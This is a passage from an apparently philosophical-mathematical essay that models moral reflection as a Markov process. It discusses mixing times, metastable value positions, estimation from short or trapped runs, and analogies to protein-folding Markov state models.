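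The stationary distribution π gives probability ε to "undecided" and (1 − ε)/2 to each conviction. An undecided reflector's next state has these same probabilities, so a reflector who starts undecided reaches π in one step. A reflector who starts with conviction 1 is at distance (1 − ε)^t/2 from π after t steps. With ε = 0.001, the mixing time is 693 steps, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

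Starting a deliberation from a neutral position works here only because the two convictions are equally durable. Suppose people abandon conviction 2 four times as often as conviction 1. In the long run, conviction 1 is then about four times as common, but an undecided reflector is still equally likely to adopt either. After one step her distribution is about 0.3 from π, and that gap closes only as people lose their convictions and choose again, which takes hundreds of steps. A short run from a neutral start therefore mostly reflects how easily people come to hold a view rather than how long they keep it.

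Even with equally durable convictions, where the chain reaches π in one step, one transcript amounts to a single draw from that long-run distribution. It ends in one conviction, and another hundred steps would probably show the same one. Twenty short runs from the undecided state would give a much better estimate of the shares than one run twenty times as long.

### Abrupt and gradual convergence

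A run that lasts half the mixing time may seem to have gone halfway toward forgetting its start. For some processes it has made almost no progress. The standard example is the riffle shuffle, in which a dealer cuts the deck in two and interleaves the halves. Levin and Peres give the distance from a perfectly random order for a deck of 52 cards:

| Shuffles | Distance from π |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.000 |
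| 5 | 0.924 |
| 6 | 0.614 |
| 7 | 0.334 |
| 8 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.043 |
| 12 | 0.011 |

The mixing time is eight shuffles, but after four the distance is still 1.000 to three decimal places, because the deck keeps detectable traces of its original order. A *rising sequence* is a longest possible run of cards that were consecutive in the new deck and still appear in the same relative order, perhaps with other cards between them. A new deck has one rising sequence, and each shuffle can at most double the number, so four shuffles leave at most 16. A random deck has about 26, so counting rising sequences almost always distinguishes it from a deck shuffled four times.

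Mathematicians call such a sudden drop a *cutoff*. Levin, Luczak and Peres prove that the model of mutually supporting judgments has one when the coupling is below 1. The drop takes roughly the same number of rounds for any n, while the wait before it grows with ln n, so the drop becomes sharper relative to the wait as n increases. Ding and colleagues prove that there is no cutoff when the coupling is above 1. The next table compares the shuffle with the model of 50 judgments at coupling 1.5, starting from one of the coherent systems.

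| Length of run | Riffle shuffle | 50 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mixing time | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| The mixing time | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| One and a half times the mixing time | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Lee (2024), in *Mixing of metastable diffusion processes with Gibbs invariant distribution*, describes the same contrast for processes that drift downhill while small random shocks push them about. If the landscape has a single valley, the process reaches the bottom quickly, and under suitable conditions its distance from π falls abruptly. If there are two valleys, the shocks have to carry the process over the ridge between them, which takes roughly e^(D/ε), where D is the height of the ridge above the starting valley and ε is the strength of the noise. Halving the noise squares this factor, so where a more careful reflector started, if she seldom moves to a less coherent view, could influence her views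 for far longer.

The slow decline is smooth only on average. Jacquier describes a magnet that stays in its old phase for a long, random time, repeatedly starting to leave and falling back, and then changes suddenly. A reflector in a metastable set would likewise make no steady progress toward the other system. She would cross abruptly, and the distribution changes gradually because different reflectors cross at different times.

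A landscape with valleys inside larger valleys has several such waiting times. Lee calculates the distance from π and finds that it hardly changes between one waiting time and the next. The four-position example shows a small version of this, with the distance falling more in the first ten steps than in the next ninety. The distance can therefore stop falling before the process is close to converging.

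For metastable processes, comparing the run's length with the relaxation time is more useful than asking whether the run has passed the mixing time. In the four-position example, a 100-step run lasts one-eighth of the relaxation time and has about a 12% chance of including a fresh draw from π. For short runs, this chance is roughly the run's length divided by the relaxation time. This rule does not hold for processes with a cutoff, where the distribution at 60% of the mixing time may still be almost as far from π as it was at the start.

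### How long people deliberate

Organized human deliberation is short, although a philosopher may reflect for forty years. A deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with briefing papers and experts, usually lasts a weekend. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017.

To compare these with the model, suppose that reconsidering one judgment takes ten minutes, so a round of 50 judgments takes a little over eight hours. Suppose too that each weekend includes 15 hours of deliberation, and that a philosopher deliberates for 1,000 hours a year. These figures and the coupling of 1.5 are guesses.

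| Deliberation | Hours | Rounds of 50 judgments | Chance of ending in the other system (50 judgments) | The same chance with 100 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 15 | 2 | 0.05% | below 0.0001% |
| Citizens' assembly | 75 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Philosopher's career | 40,000 | 4,800 | 46% | 0.2% |

With 50 judgments, the career is long enough that the philosopher's starting system has little influence on where she ends up, but with 100 judgments, her starting system determines the outcome 499 times in 500. The weekend events are far too short for participants' starting systems to lose their influence in either case. Participants could still change their minds about the policy in front of them, since most such changes would be moves within a system, like the swaps between A1 and A2.

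Computers can run more rounds, but the average time to cross from one system of judgments to another still grows exponentially with the number of judgments. The language-model runs described earlier lasted between 5 and 80 rounds. With 200 judgments, a simulation that completed one round every second would need nearly 4,000 years, on average, to cross, which is long even compared with some proposals for a very long reflection.

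A more direct approach is to measure how often people change their views. The PhilPapers surveys asked professional philosophers many of the same questions in 2009 and 2020, and some philosophers answered both times. We can estimate a relaxation time from two such surveys if we know how many people switched views in each direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people answer both surveys. In 2009, 80 hold view A and 120 hold view B. By 2020, 12 people have moved from A to B and 12 from B to A. The chance of moving over eleven years is then 12/80 = 0.15 from A and 12/120 = 0.10 from B. By the two-state formula, the influence of the starting view shrinks to 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75 of its original size in eleven years. This is a factor of 0.974 a year, so the relaxation time is about 39 years, roughly the length of a career.

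The overall shares in this example are 40% and 60% in both years. Someone who saw only these published totals could not tell this group from one in which nobody changed their mind.

Even with the movements in both directions, the estimate is unreliable because some apparent changes are errors, as when a respondent misreads a question or has no firm view and ticks a different box each time. Suppose views split evenly, nobody changes their mind, and each answer has a 6% chance of being wrong. The two surveys would then disagree for about 11% of people, and the same calculation would give a relaxation time of about 43 years when the true one is infinite. A third survey would help to separate error from real change. If people change their minds at a constant rate, the link between the first and third surveys is weaker than the link between the first and second (0.56 against 0.75 in the invented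 example), whereas if all the changes are errors, the two links are equally strong.

People also differ in how readily they change. If half of them never change and the other half hold views unrelated to their starting ones within eleven years, the surveys give a factor of 0.5 and a relaxation time of about 16 years, which describes neither half. Those who answer twice are the people who stayed in the profession, and some of their changes will come from fashion or new colleagues rather than argument. Reflection under better conditions could be faster than this if people met more of the relevant arguments, or slower if they stopped changing their minds for bad reasons.

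## Recognizing a state that only looks final

Suppose a reflector has worked through 100 arguments and her main commitments have not moved. She may have reached the end of reflection, or she may be in a metastable set that she would leave if she continued. Her behaviour can be the same in both cases. If we removed B1 and B2 from the four-position example, she would swap between A1 and A2 forever, spending half her time in each. With B1 and B2 present, she does the same for an average of 1,000 steps before crossing.

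### Distributions that barely change

One more step leaves π unchanged. Jayakumar and colleagues relax this condition and call a distribution η-metastable if one step changes it by at most η in total variation distance. For a reflector who is equally likely to be at A1 or A2, η is 0.001, which gave the earlier lower bound of 550 steps to get close to π. The true figure is higher, about 930, because the bound is based on the initial speed at which her distribution moves toward π, and that movement slows as less probability remains in A and some returns from B.

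Auletta and colleagues add a time limit. They call a distribution (ε, T)-metastable if a process that starts from it stays within ε of it for at least T steps. Since T steps can change a distribution by at most T times η, the even split between A1 and A2 is (0.05, 50)-metastable. They also define a *pseudo-mixing time*, the number of steps the process needs to come within ε of such a distribution from the worst start in a given set. For starts in A and ε = 0.05, the pseudo-mixing time is five steps.

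The even split is the local equilibrium of A. To find the local equilibrium of any metastable set, take the probabilities that π gives to its states and scale them up so that they add to 1. (A close relative is the quasi-stationary distribution, which describes a process that happens not to have left yet. It gives slightly less weight to states near the exit. If only A2 had an exit, with probability 0.002 a step, it would give A2 49.9% instead of 50%.)

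In *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2012) explain the time limit by comparing a stationary distribution, which holds for every generation, with a metastable one, which holds for the generations that live in one era. Whether a value position looks final therefore depends on how long someone watches it.

Steady opinion in a population can mislead in the same way, because a mixture of metastable distributions is also metastable. If a society starts evenly split between A and B and everyone follows the transition rule of the four-position example, the share in A falls by less than 0.04 percentage points a step. It is still 46% after 100 steps, although its long-run value is 20%. Poll results that barely change are therefore weak evidence that a society has reached π.

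Persistent disagreement can also be metastable. Auletta and colleagues study a game in which players benefit only if all of them choose the same strategy. While the others disagree among themselves, a player's choice makes no difference to her payoff, so she picks at random. Suppose 20 people choose between two positions, and consensus is valuable enough that under π they are unanimous more than 99% of the time. From a mixed start, they still need roughly half a million steps, or 26,000 rounds, to reach consensus. Until then, individuals keep changing sides, but the distribution over patterns of disagreement hardly changes. An observer would probably conclude that reflection leaves this group divided.

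### Settling, leaving and jumping

*Metastable Markov chains* (Landim, 2018) illustrates behaviour inside and between metastable sets with a random walk on four large cubes of grid points, arranged in a ring so that neighbouring cubes share a single corner point. In a cube with sides of N points, the walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point in a time of order N², but the walk takes a time of order N³ to find a shared corner. For N = 100, N² is ten thousand and N³ is a million. Where the walk started in the cube therefore stops mattering long before it leaves, so it is equally likely to reach either corner. Its movements from cube to cube then follow a Markov chain with four states.

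Beltrán and Landim (2010), in *Metastability of reversible finite state Markov processes*, prove that reversible processes with finitely many states behave like this in general, in the limit as fast and slow moves grow further apart in speed. The process visits every state in a metastable set before it leaves. The exit time is memoryless and independent of where the process goes next. The jumps between sets form a smaller Markov chain. On a longer time scale, several sets can merge into one larger set, which the process again explores thoroughly before leaving.

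Memoryless means that the time already spent in the set does not affect how much longer the reflector will stay. With an exit probability of 0.001 per step, a reflector in A has about a 90% chance of staying another 100 steps, whether she arrived ten steps ago or ten thousand. People may not be memoryless. If convictions harden the longer they are held, someone who has held a view for thirty years is less likely to drop it next year than a recent convert, and a model of her needs to include how long she has held it.

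These results suggest two checks on a transcript. The first is whether the reflector has moved back and forth among the neighbouring positions. In the example, a reflector in A has only a 0.5% chance of leaving before she has tried both A1 and A2, so a run that has stayed at one of them throughout may not even have reached local equilibrium. The second is whether a reflector who appears to have left a set has settled in the new one. When Landim's walk reaches a corner, it steps back and forth between the two cubes many times, and half the time it ends up back in the cube it came from. It is therefore better to count a crossing only after the reflector has settled. If she adopts liberty first for three steps and then returns to welfare first, she has not made two crossings.

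A completed crossing gives a little information about π. Beltrán and Landim show that, in the limit, the process never jumps from one set to another whose long-run probability is of a smaller order. So if a reflector crosses from A to B and settles there, B is unlikely to be vastly rarer than A in the long run.

Some processes have no such separation of time scales. Landim's counterexample is a walk on lines of N points that meet at a common point. Settling within a line and reaching its end both take the walk a time of order N², so it may leave the line before it has settled. Ferraioli and Ventre construct a game with no metastable distributions, which by their definition must stay stable for a time that grows faster than any power of the number of players. If a person's reflection behaves like these processes, there may be no values that she has settled on for now.

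### Why short runs usually look settled

A run that is far too short to mix will normally look settled. Liu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Stationary Distributions*, prove a theorem to this effect for every reversible process with finitely many states. They measure the gap between the current distribution ν and π by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(ν‖π) = Σ ν(x) ln[ν(x)/π(x)], summed over all states x,

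which is zero only when the two are equal. A distribution is *ε-locally stationary* if this divergence is falling at a rate of at most ε per step. (In their version the process takes its steps at random moments, one per unit of time on average, so the divergence falls continuously.) Let π_min be the smallest probability in π, and run the process from any start for a time

T = ln(1/π_min)/(δε).

Then at a moment chosen at random from the run, the distribution is ε-locally stationary with probability at least 1 − δ.

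The proof uses the fact that the divergence is at most ln(1/π_min) at the start, never rises and never goes below zero. Its average rate of fall over the run is therefore at most ln(1/π_min)/T, which equals δε. If it fell faster than ε for more than a fraction δ of the time, the average would exceed δε.

The mixing time does not appear in the formula, and ln(1/π_min) is usually modest even when mixing takes extremely long. The reflector with 200 mutually supporting judgments at coupling 1.5 has a mixing time of about 40 billion rounds. Her least probable states are the evenly split ones, and ln(1/π_min) is about 163. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the formula gives T = 3.3 billion steps, or 16 million rounds of 200 steps. An ε-locally stationary distribution changes by at most √(ε/2) = 0.0005 in one step, and so by at most 0.1 in a round. For at least nine-tenths of those 16 million rounds,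 then, her distribution barely changes from one step to the next, although her mixing time is about 2,500 times as long. These figures hold for any starting point, and she settles much sooner if she begins close to one of the two coherent systems.

Nearly all long runs of reversible processes have this property, whether or not they have mixed, so it can't be used to tell which ones have mixed. The theorem concerns the distribution over many possible reflectors, while a transcript follows only one. But a single reflector in a locally stationary phase will typically visit the same positions about equally often in one stretch of the transcript and the next, which is what most people would mean by settled. The theorem also depends on reversibility, because a process that goes round a large loop in one direction can keep moving visibly for as long as it runs.

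Local stationarity can occur without a trap. Liu and colleagues point to a random walk around a circle, where no set of positions is especially hard to leave. On a circle of 1,000 positions, a walker who has taken 10,000 steps is typically within 100 or 200 positions of her starting point, so she is still unlikely to be on most of the circle. Yet one more step changes the distribution of her position by only about 0.00002. That distribution would keep widening slowly, without any sudden jump.

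A stricter definition helps separate these cases. Jayakumar and colleagues call a distribution *η-strongly metastable* if it violates detailed balance by at most η. They measure the violation by adding up the net probability that flows between each pair of states in one step. For the even split in A, this total is 0.001, the same as the change in the distribution, because the only imbalance is at the exit. For the walker on the circle, it is about 0.004, more than 100 times the change in the distribution. Probability flows outward almost everywhere, but most positions receive nearly as much as they lose.

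### What one quiet run proves

Suppose a run starts in a set A and has probability p of leaving it at each step. The chance that it stays in A for 100 steps is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is 0.0295. Observing such a run therefore gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3% per step. If p were much higher, the run would probably have left A.

Below that bound, the run barely separates the possibilities:

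| Exit probability p | Average stay in A | Chance of 100 quiet steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33 steps | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 0.99 |
| 0 | forever | 1 |

Someone who first thinks it equally likely that A is permanent (p = 0) and that p is 0.001 should, after seeing the run, put the probability that A is permanent at 52.5%. Lowering the upper bound on p to 0.001 takes about 3,000 steps without an exit, or three times the average stay at that exit probability. A run without an exit, however long, is compatible with an average stay of about the same length, so it cannot show that a position is absorbing.

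A single exit doesn't give a precise estimate of the average stay either. If the reflector leaves A at step 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 steps to about 2,400.

A quiet run gives no information about the return probability q, because the reflector never reaches B. Yet the long-run share of A, q/(p + q), depends on q. The next table keeps p at 0.001 and varies q.

| Return probability q | Long-run share of A | Chance of 100 quiet steps in A |
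|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.00025 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 0.90 |

The transcript is equally probable in every row, so it is no evidence for a world in which welfare first is nearly everyone's final view over one in which it is a rare and temporary phase. Continuing the run while she stays in A improves only the estimate of p. Her starting point could help if a long earlier process with the same transition rule had left her in A, because it would then be one draw from π. But people usually get their starting values from upbringing and culture, and there is little reason to think these follow the same rule as careful reflection.

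This also affects a common argument for a moral view, that it has survived every objection so far and so would probably survive reflection in general. Survival is evidence against a high exit probability, but a rival view might have survived just as well if the person had started with it. In the four-position example, B has a 97.5% chance of lasting 100 steps, against 90% for A. Comparing the two views requires knowing how durable the rival is for people who hold it.

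A quiet run does measure behavior inside the set. In 100 steps, a reflector in A swaps between A1 and A2 about 20 times, which is enough to estimate the share of time she spends in each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. For some questions, this is enough. In the model of 50 judgments, the two coherent systems are mirror images, so a run trapped near X correctly shows that about 93% of her judgments come to agree with a single system. But it doesn't show that, in the long run, she would spend half her time near Y.

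Rajaraman and Wu (2026), in *Markov Chains Approximate Message Passing*, prove a result of this kind for a problem in statistics. The task is to recover a hidden pattern of N plus and minus signs from noisy data, using a process that updates one sign at a time. Reversing every sign leaves the long-run probability of a pattern unchanged, and a process stuck near one version takes exponentially long to reach the other. They show that after roughly N⁴ steps from any start, the output matches the hidden pattern, apart from the overall reversal, almost exactly as well as a draw from π would. The proof needs a technical condition that earlier work has established for only part of the range they consider. The method works because the two halves of π are equally good for this purpose, whereas with welfare first and liberty first, the question is which half to choose.

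### Measuring the relaxation time from a single run

If a run left A and came back several times, one could try to estimate the relaxation time from it and then check whether the run was long enough. Statisticians have worked out that this generally takes a run many times longer than the relaxation time.

Even a fast process can be hard to measure if one of its states is rare. Suppose a reflector leaves her usual position with probability 0.0025 a step. In one version she returns with probability 0.5 a step, and in another with probability 0.75. The gap that sets the relaxation time is the sum of the leaving and returning probabilities, which is 0.5025 in the first version and 0.7525 in the second. With probability 0.78, she never leaves her usual position in 100 steps, and the two versions then give identical transcripts. No single estimate can be within 1/8 of both gaps, so any method will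 miss by 1/8 or more with probability at least 0.39 in at least one version. The relaxation time is two steps or less in both versions, so the run lasted at least 50 relaxation times, but we couldn't establish that from the transcript.

Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, prove a general limit on estimating the gap from a short run. For any number c below 1/4 and any method that uses at most 1/(4c) steps, there is a two-state process for which the estimate is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. That process has a gap of at least 1/2, and each of its states has a long-run share of at least c. A 100-step run therefore can't reliably measure the gap if some state might have a long-run share as low as 0.25%.

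Their second lower bound concerns processes with many states. With d states, any method needs a run of order d ln d times the relaxation time to guarantee an estimate within a constant factor, even when all states are about equally common in π. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015), an earlier version of the work, has a slightly weaker bound that is easier to picture. It requires the run to visit each state, on average, about as many times as there are steps in the relaxation time.

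For d = 4 and a relaxation time of 800 steps, d ln d times the relaxation time is about 4,400 steps, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For 50 separate yes-or-no judgments, d is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and no run could be long enough. These bounds apply when we know only that the process is reversible and converges. If we can justify grouping the states, or using a model with a few parameters such as the coupling β, we have much less to estimate. But we can't justify those assumptions from a quiet run for positions it never reached, so we need other evidence for them.

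Matching results show that for reversible processes, a run of order 1/π_min times the relaxation time is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. In the four-position example, this is 8,000 steps before constants, but a direct calculation gives a better idea of how long a run must be in practice. A reflector takes 5,000 steps on average to go from A to B and back, so a run of 100,000 steps contains about 20 crossings in each direction. Estimating p and q from those crossings gives the gap with a typical error of about 18%.

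Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, show that the required run length grows with the inverse square of the permitted relative error, so halving the error takes a run four times as long. They also drop the assumption of reversibility, so they estimate the pseudo-spectral gap instead of the ordinary gap. Combining k steps of the process with k steps of its time-reversed version always gives a reversible process. The pseudo-spectral gap is the largest value, over all k, of that combined process's gap divided by k. If this value is g, the mixing time lies between 1/(2g) and (ln(1/π_min) + 2.4)/g.

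Their lower bound for estimating g has a similar form, d/g divided by the square of the relative error. The method they prove to work may need a much longer run, because the run length its guarantee requires grows with 1/g³. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (2022) summarizes a later approach that estimates the mixing time directly. In the worst case, its guarantee requires a run of order d/π_min times the mixing time, which is about 37,000 steps for the four positions, again before constants.

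Hsu and colleagues also give a procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run of a reversible process, without needing π or the gap in advance. The interval narrows roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the run's length. This is the most useful of these tools for someone with a long transcript, since the interval can show that the mixing time might be enormous. However, the procedure takes the list of states as given and assumes that the process can get from each state to every other, so it doesn't guard against a position missing from the list or a creed that nobody leaves.

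Much of the difficulty comes from having to follow a single path wherever it goes. Wolfer and Kontorovich note that the problem is considerably simpler if the process can be restarted from any chosen state. We can't restart a person's deliberation this way, but we can start a simulated one in B as easily as in A.

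## Recovering the long-run distribution from short or trapped runs

A few thousand short simulations, some started in A and some in B, are enough to estimate the exit probability p and the return probability q. If every available run is stuck in the same metastable set, we can sometimes infer the rest of π from how the reflector's judgments vary inside that set.

### Many short runs from different starts

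Take 5,000 copies of the reflector in the four-position example. Start 1,000 in A and 4,000 in B, and stop each after 100 steps. Most copies never leave the pair they started in, but together they spend about 100,000 steps in A and 400,000 in B. We should therefore see about 100 crossings in each direction. Dividing crossings by steps gives p = 0.001 and q = 0.00025, so

π(A)/π(B) = q/p = 0.25.

A count of 100 has a typical error of 10%, and the ratio of two such counts has a typical error of 14%. The estimate of π(A) is therefore 20%, plus or minus about two percentage points, even though no run is longer than one-eighth of the relaxation time.

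The estimate uses the crossings and ignores where the runs end. If 2,500 copies started in each pair, about 46% of all the copies would finish in A, mainly because half of them began there. There would be about 240 crossings out of A and 65 into it, and the ratio would still be near 0.25, again with an error of 14%. So we don't need to know π to choose the starts.

One run of 500,000 steps would contain just as many crossings, so the short runs save time here but not computation. If a step takes a minute, the long run lasts almost a year, while 5,000 copies running in parallel finish in under two hours.

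Chemists have used this method for more than twenty years to study proteins, which can take far longer to fold than a computer can simulate. They build a *Markov state model* by sorting the molecule's possible shapes into groups, running many short simulations, and counting the moves between groups. The share of moves from group i that end in group j estimates one entry of a transition rule, and solving for the distribution that this rule leaves unchanged gives π. Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011) explain in *Markov models of molecular kinetics* that each run only needs to be long enough to reach local equilibrium within its group.

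In *Constructing the equilibrium ensemble of folding pathways from short off-equilibrium simulations*, Noé, Schütte and colleagues (2009) applied the method to part of a protein called PinWW, which takes about 100 times as long to fold as each simulation lasted. Their results agreed well with laboratory measurements of folding. They also found misfolded shapes that trap the molecule and slow folding considerably.

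A more extreme case is the protein NTL9(1-39), which takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. The simulations in *Molecular simulation of ab initio protein folding for a millisecond folder NTL9(1-39)* ran for at most about 40 microseconds. If folding is memoryless, the protein should fold in fewer than 3% of runs that short. It folded in a small number of them, and the folding rate estimated from those runs agreed with the measured rate of about 640 per second.

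Chemists can check these estimates in a laboratory, but we have no outside measurement of π for values. The best available check is to run some deliberations much longer and see whether they cross between states as often as the short runs predict.

### Errors from grouping and from the choice of starts

Sorting states into groups usually gives the process a memory, as when A2 and B1 shared the label "moderate". In *Markov state models revisited*, Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) use a small example to show that grouping distorts π less than one might expect. A walker on a line of eight positions steps left or right with probability 1/3 each, and otherwise stays put. At either end, where only one step is possible, the walker stays put with probability 2/3. They group the positions into four pairs of neighbours. The grouped model correctly gives each pair a long-run share of 1/4.

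The grouped model's travel times are badly wrong. We calculate from their matrices that a walker who starts at the second position takes 60 steps on average to reach the last pair, while the grouped model gives 36. A walker who has just entered a pair from the left is at its left edge and may well step straight back, but in the grouped model she is equally likely to be at either position. A grouping can therefore be adequate for estimating π even if it would give a poor estimate of the relaxation time.

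The usual remedy for travel times is to compare positions several steps apart instead of one step apart. This interval, the *lag*, should be much longer than the process takes to settle within a group and much shorter than it takes to leave. For the four positions, a lag of 30 steps would do. A finer grouping also helps. Prinz and colleagues simulated a process with two valleys and found that a two-group model needed a lag of about 2,000 steps to estimate the slowest timescale to within 3%. With extra groups near the ridge between the valleys, about 500 steps were enough. For a deliberation, this suggests separate labels for people wavering between welfare first and liberty first.

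Even the estimate of π depends on where in each group the runs start. Suppose a designer starts the copies in B by writing them an opening paragraph in defence of liberty. It may be a weaker defence than someone who had reached the view by reflection would give. If 5% of the 4,000 copies abandon the view within a few steps, that adds 200 early crossings to the 100 or so genuine ones, and the estimate of π(A) rises from 20% to about 44%.

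Discarding the opening steps of each run would remove this error, provided that the copies settle quickly. *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* (Nüske, Wu and colleagues, 2017) derives a correction for runs that start away from local equilibrium, and the correction works even with a short lag. Aristoff and colleagues recommend the RiteWeight algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the weight of each run to make the weighted runs consistent with a stationary distribution.

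None of these corrections helps with a metastable set in which nobody thinks to start a run. Suppose a reflector in B can also move to another position, C, with probability one in a million per step, and leaves C with probability one in ten million per step. C then holds 89% of π. But the 5,000 runs spend only 400,000 steps in B in total, so there is a 67% chance that none of them enters C. In that case the experimenter would correctly conclude that B is four times as common as A in the long run, but would miss that A and B together hold only 11% of π.

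### Deliberators that nobody can copy

All of this requires a reflector we can copy and restart. Jayakumar and colleagues point out that when a sampler can be reset, running it repeatedly for the same length of time gives independent samples from one distribution. A person can't be reset, because she remembers the last deliberation. We also can't place her in B. She can argue for liberty first as an exercise, but this doesn't show how readily she would give it up if she believed it.

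We could instead follow different people, some who already hold A and some who already hold B. This works if they all share one transition rule. If half of them would spend 90% of their time in A in the long run and the other half 10%, pooling everyone's changes of mind would give a long-run share of 50%, which is correct for the population but not for any of its members. Using this method on societies is even harder, because there are few of them and they influence one another.

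Simulating a person avoids these problems only if the simulation is accurate for views the real person has never held. A model of a lifelong utilitarian might draw on everything she has written. But if it starts from the view that liberty comes first, it has no record of how she would think from there, so its return probability q depends on what its builders or training data supply. Running five thousand copies would measure the simulation's q precisely, but hers might differ.

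### Why samples from a trapped region carry information about π

If all the evidence comes from inside one metastable set, there are no crossings to count. Jayakumar and colleagues prove that under certain conditions we can recover π anyway. Their theorem concerns the strongly metastable distributions of the previous section. In symbols, a distribution ν is η-strongly metastable if

½ Σ |ν(x)P(x, y) − ν(y)P(y, x)| ≤ η, summed over all states x and y.

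For the local equilibrium of any set S, the violation occurs entirely at the exit, as it did for the even split in A, so η equals the conductance Φ(S).

The argument concerns *single-variable conditionals*. In the model of mutually supporting judgments, these are the probabilities that one judgment agrees with X, given all the others. It goes as follows:

1. Take two states, x and y, that differ in one judgment. Given all the other judgments, the odds on that one are π(x)/π(y).
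2. In a reversible process, detailed balance makes this ratio equal to P(y, x)/P(x, y), so it depends only on the moves between x and y.
3. A trapped distribution ν comes from the same transition rule and nearly satisfies detailed balance. Its ratio ν(x)/ν(y) must therefore usually be close to π(x)/π(y).
4. The two ratios can differ greatly where x is inside the region and y is outside. But a trapped process seldom visits such edges.

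The third step is especially simple for a local equilibrium because ν(x) is π(x)/π(S) inside S, so the unknown π(S) cancels when we divide ν(x) by ν(y).

For the reflector with 50 judgments at coupling 1.5, let S be the set of states in which more than half of her judgments agree with X. The total variation distance between the local equilibrium of S and π is 0.5, because half of π is outside S. The conductance of S is about 0.00007 per step. By the theorem, the conditionals for a typical judgment are wrong by no more than about 0.00007 on average, so they are almost exactly right even though the trapped samples miss half of π.

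We can also recover the long-run distribution by combining samples from several runs stuck in different places. The samples can be mixed in any proportions, so we don't need to know how common each place is in the long run.

### Fitting the conditionals

To get from conditionals to π, we need a family of possible models and a rule for choosing among them. With *pseudo-likelihood*, we compute the probability a model gives each judgment in a sample given the other judgments in that sample, and choose the model with the highest product of these probabilities across all samples. A model can score well even if it makes the whole trapped region extremely improbable.

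*Maximum likelihood*, the more familiar rule, chooses the model that gives the samples themselves the highest probability. If the samples come from a region that is rare in the long run, the true model gives them a low probability. The rule then chooses a false model in which that region is common over the true one, and more data from the same region doesn't correct the error.

Jayakumar and colleagues compared the two rules on the magnet model that the earlier section used for mutually supporting judgments. In those terms, the reflector has 5,000 judgments, a coupling β of 1.2 and a slight lean h of 0.04 toward Y. The log-odds that a judgment agrees with X are 2(βs − h), where s is the net support for X among the others. A run that starts with every judgment agreeing with X settles at about 78% agreement and stays there, even though the long-run probability of an X majority is less than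 1 in 10^100.

Pseudo-likelihood recovered both β and h accurately from about four billion samples of this trapped run. Maximum likelihood wrongly estimated a lean toward X because the samples favoured X.

The recovered values of β and h imply a second coherent system that the run never visited. The lean shows up inside X because, at any given level of support from her other judgments, the reflector adopts X's verdict slightly less often than the coupling alone would predict. Once we know β and h, we can find every level of agreement at which the chance of adopting X's verdict equals the share of judgments that already agree with X. One is 78%, where the run settled. Another is 14%, where the other 86% of judgments agree with Y. Between them, at 61%, is a tipping point below which she would tend to slide toward Y.

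A harder test used 24 variables with three possible values each, linked in groups of three by 36 interactions. The fit started from 72 candidate interactions, including all 36 real ones. Jayakumar and colleagues restarted the process 16 times from random states, let it run for 10,000 steps each time before collecting samples, and kept every tenth sample. With enough samples, the fit clearly separated the real interactions from the false ones.

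Some features of π carry over to a trapped run without any fitting. In their work on locally stationary distributions, Liu and colleagues study how to find a large group of mutual strangers in a network of n people where nobody knows more than d others and no three people all know one another. A process that adds or removes one person at a time can take exponentially long to mix, but it soon finds groups of at least about (n ln d)/(4d) people on average. The proof that a group drawn from π would be large considers one person and her acquaintances at a time, so it also works for a trapped run. A trapped deliberation may likewise be good evidence about features of π that depend on how each judgment fits with its neighbours, but poor evidence about which system is more common.

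### Whether reflection meets the conditions

The fit estimates how judgments depend on one another from samples in which some of them disagree with X. Such samples are rarest in the deepest traps, so those traps are the least informative. At coupling 4, for example, all 50 of a reflector's judgments would agree with X in about 98% of samples.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. At coupling 1.5, an error of 0.01 in the lean changes the estimated odds between the two systems by a factor of more than 2 with 50 judgments and about 5,000 with 500. So trapped samples can give good evidence that a second system exists long before they show how common it is.

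For 50 judgments, I calculate from the model that estimating those odds to within a factor of two typically takes about 20,000 independent samples, even with the most efficient method.

These samples need to be several rounds apart to be independent, so collecting them would take on the order of 100,000 rounds. The reflector crosses from one system to the other every 4,000 rounds on average, so waiting for her to cross would be faster. With 200 judgments, the same precision takes between one and two million samples, or perhaps ten million rounds, while a crossing takes 120 billion rounds. The method is worth using only when the trap is very deep and the judgments inside it still vary.

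**Independent samples.** A simulation can produce millions of samples, but the philosopher's career of 4,800 rounds would supply only about 1,000 that are far enough apart. Surveying 20,000 people who all hold some version of X would provide more, but their answers can be correlated for reasons other than coupling. If some respondents had a religious upbringing and others did not, their answers on many questions would be correlated even if no judgment supported any other, and this correlation would appear in the fit as coupling.

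**The right family of models.** The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates. Suppose a reflector's judgments in favour of X support one another as before, but her judgments in favour of Y do not. She behaves exactly like the original reflector while most of her judgments agree with X, so no amount of data from inside X can distinguish the two. The usual fit would wrongly predict a coherent system Y. The fit also can't include a judgment that nobody put on the list, such as one that uses a concept people acquire only after adopting Y.

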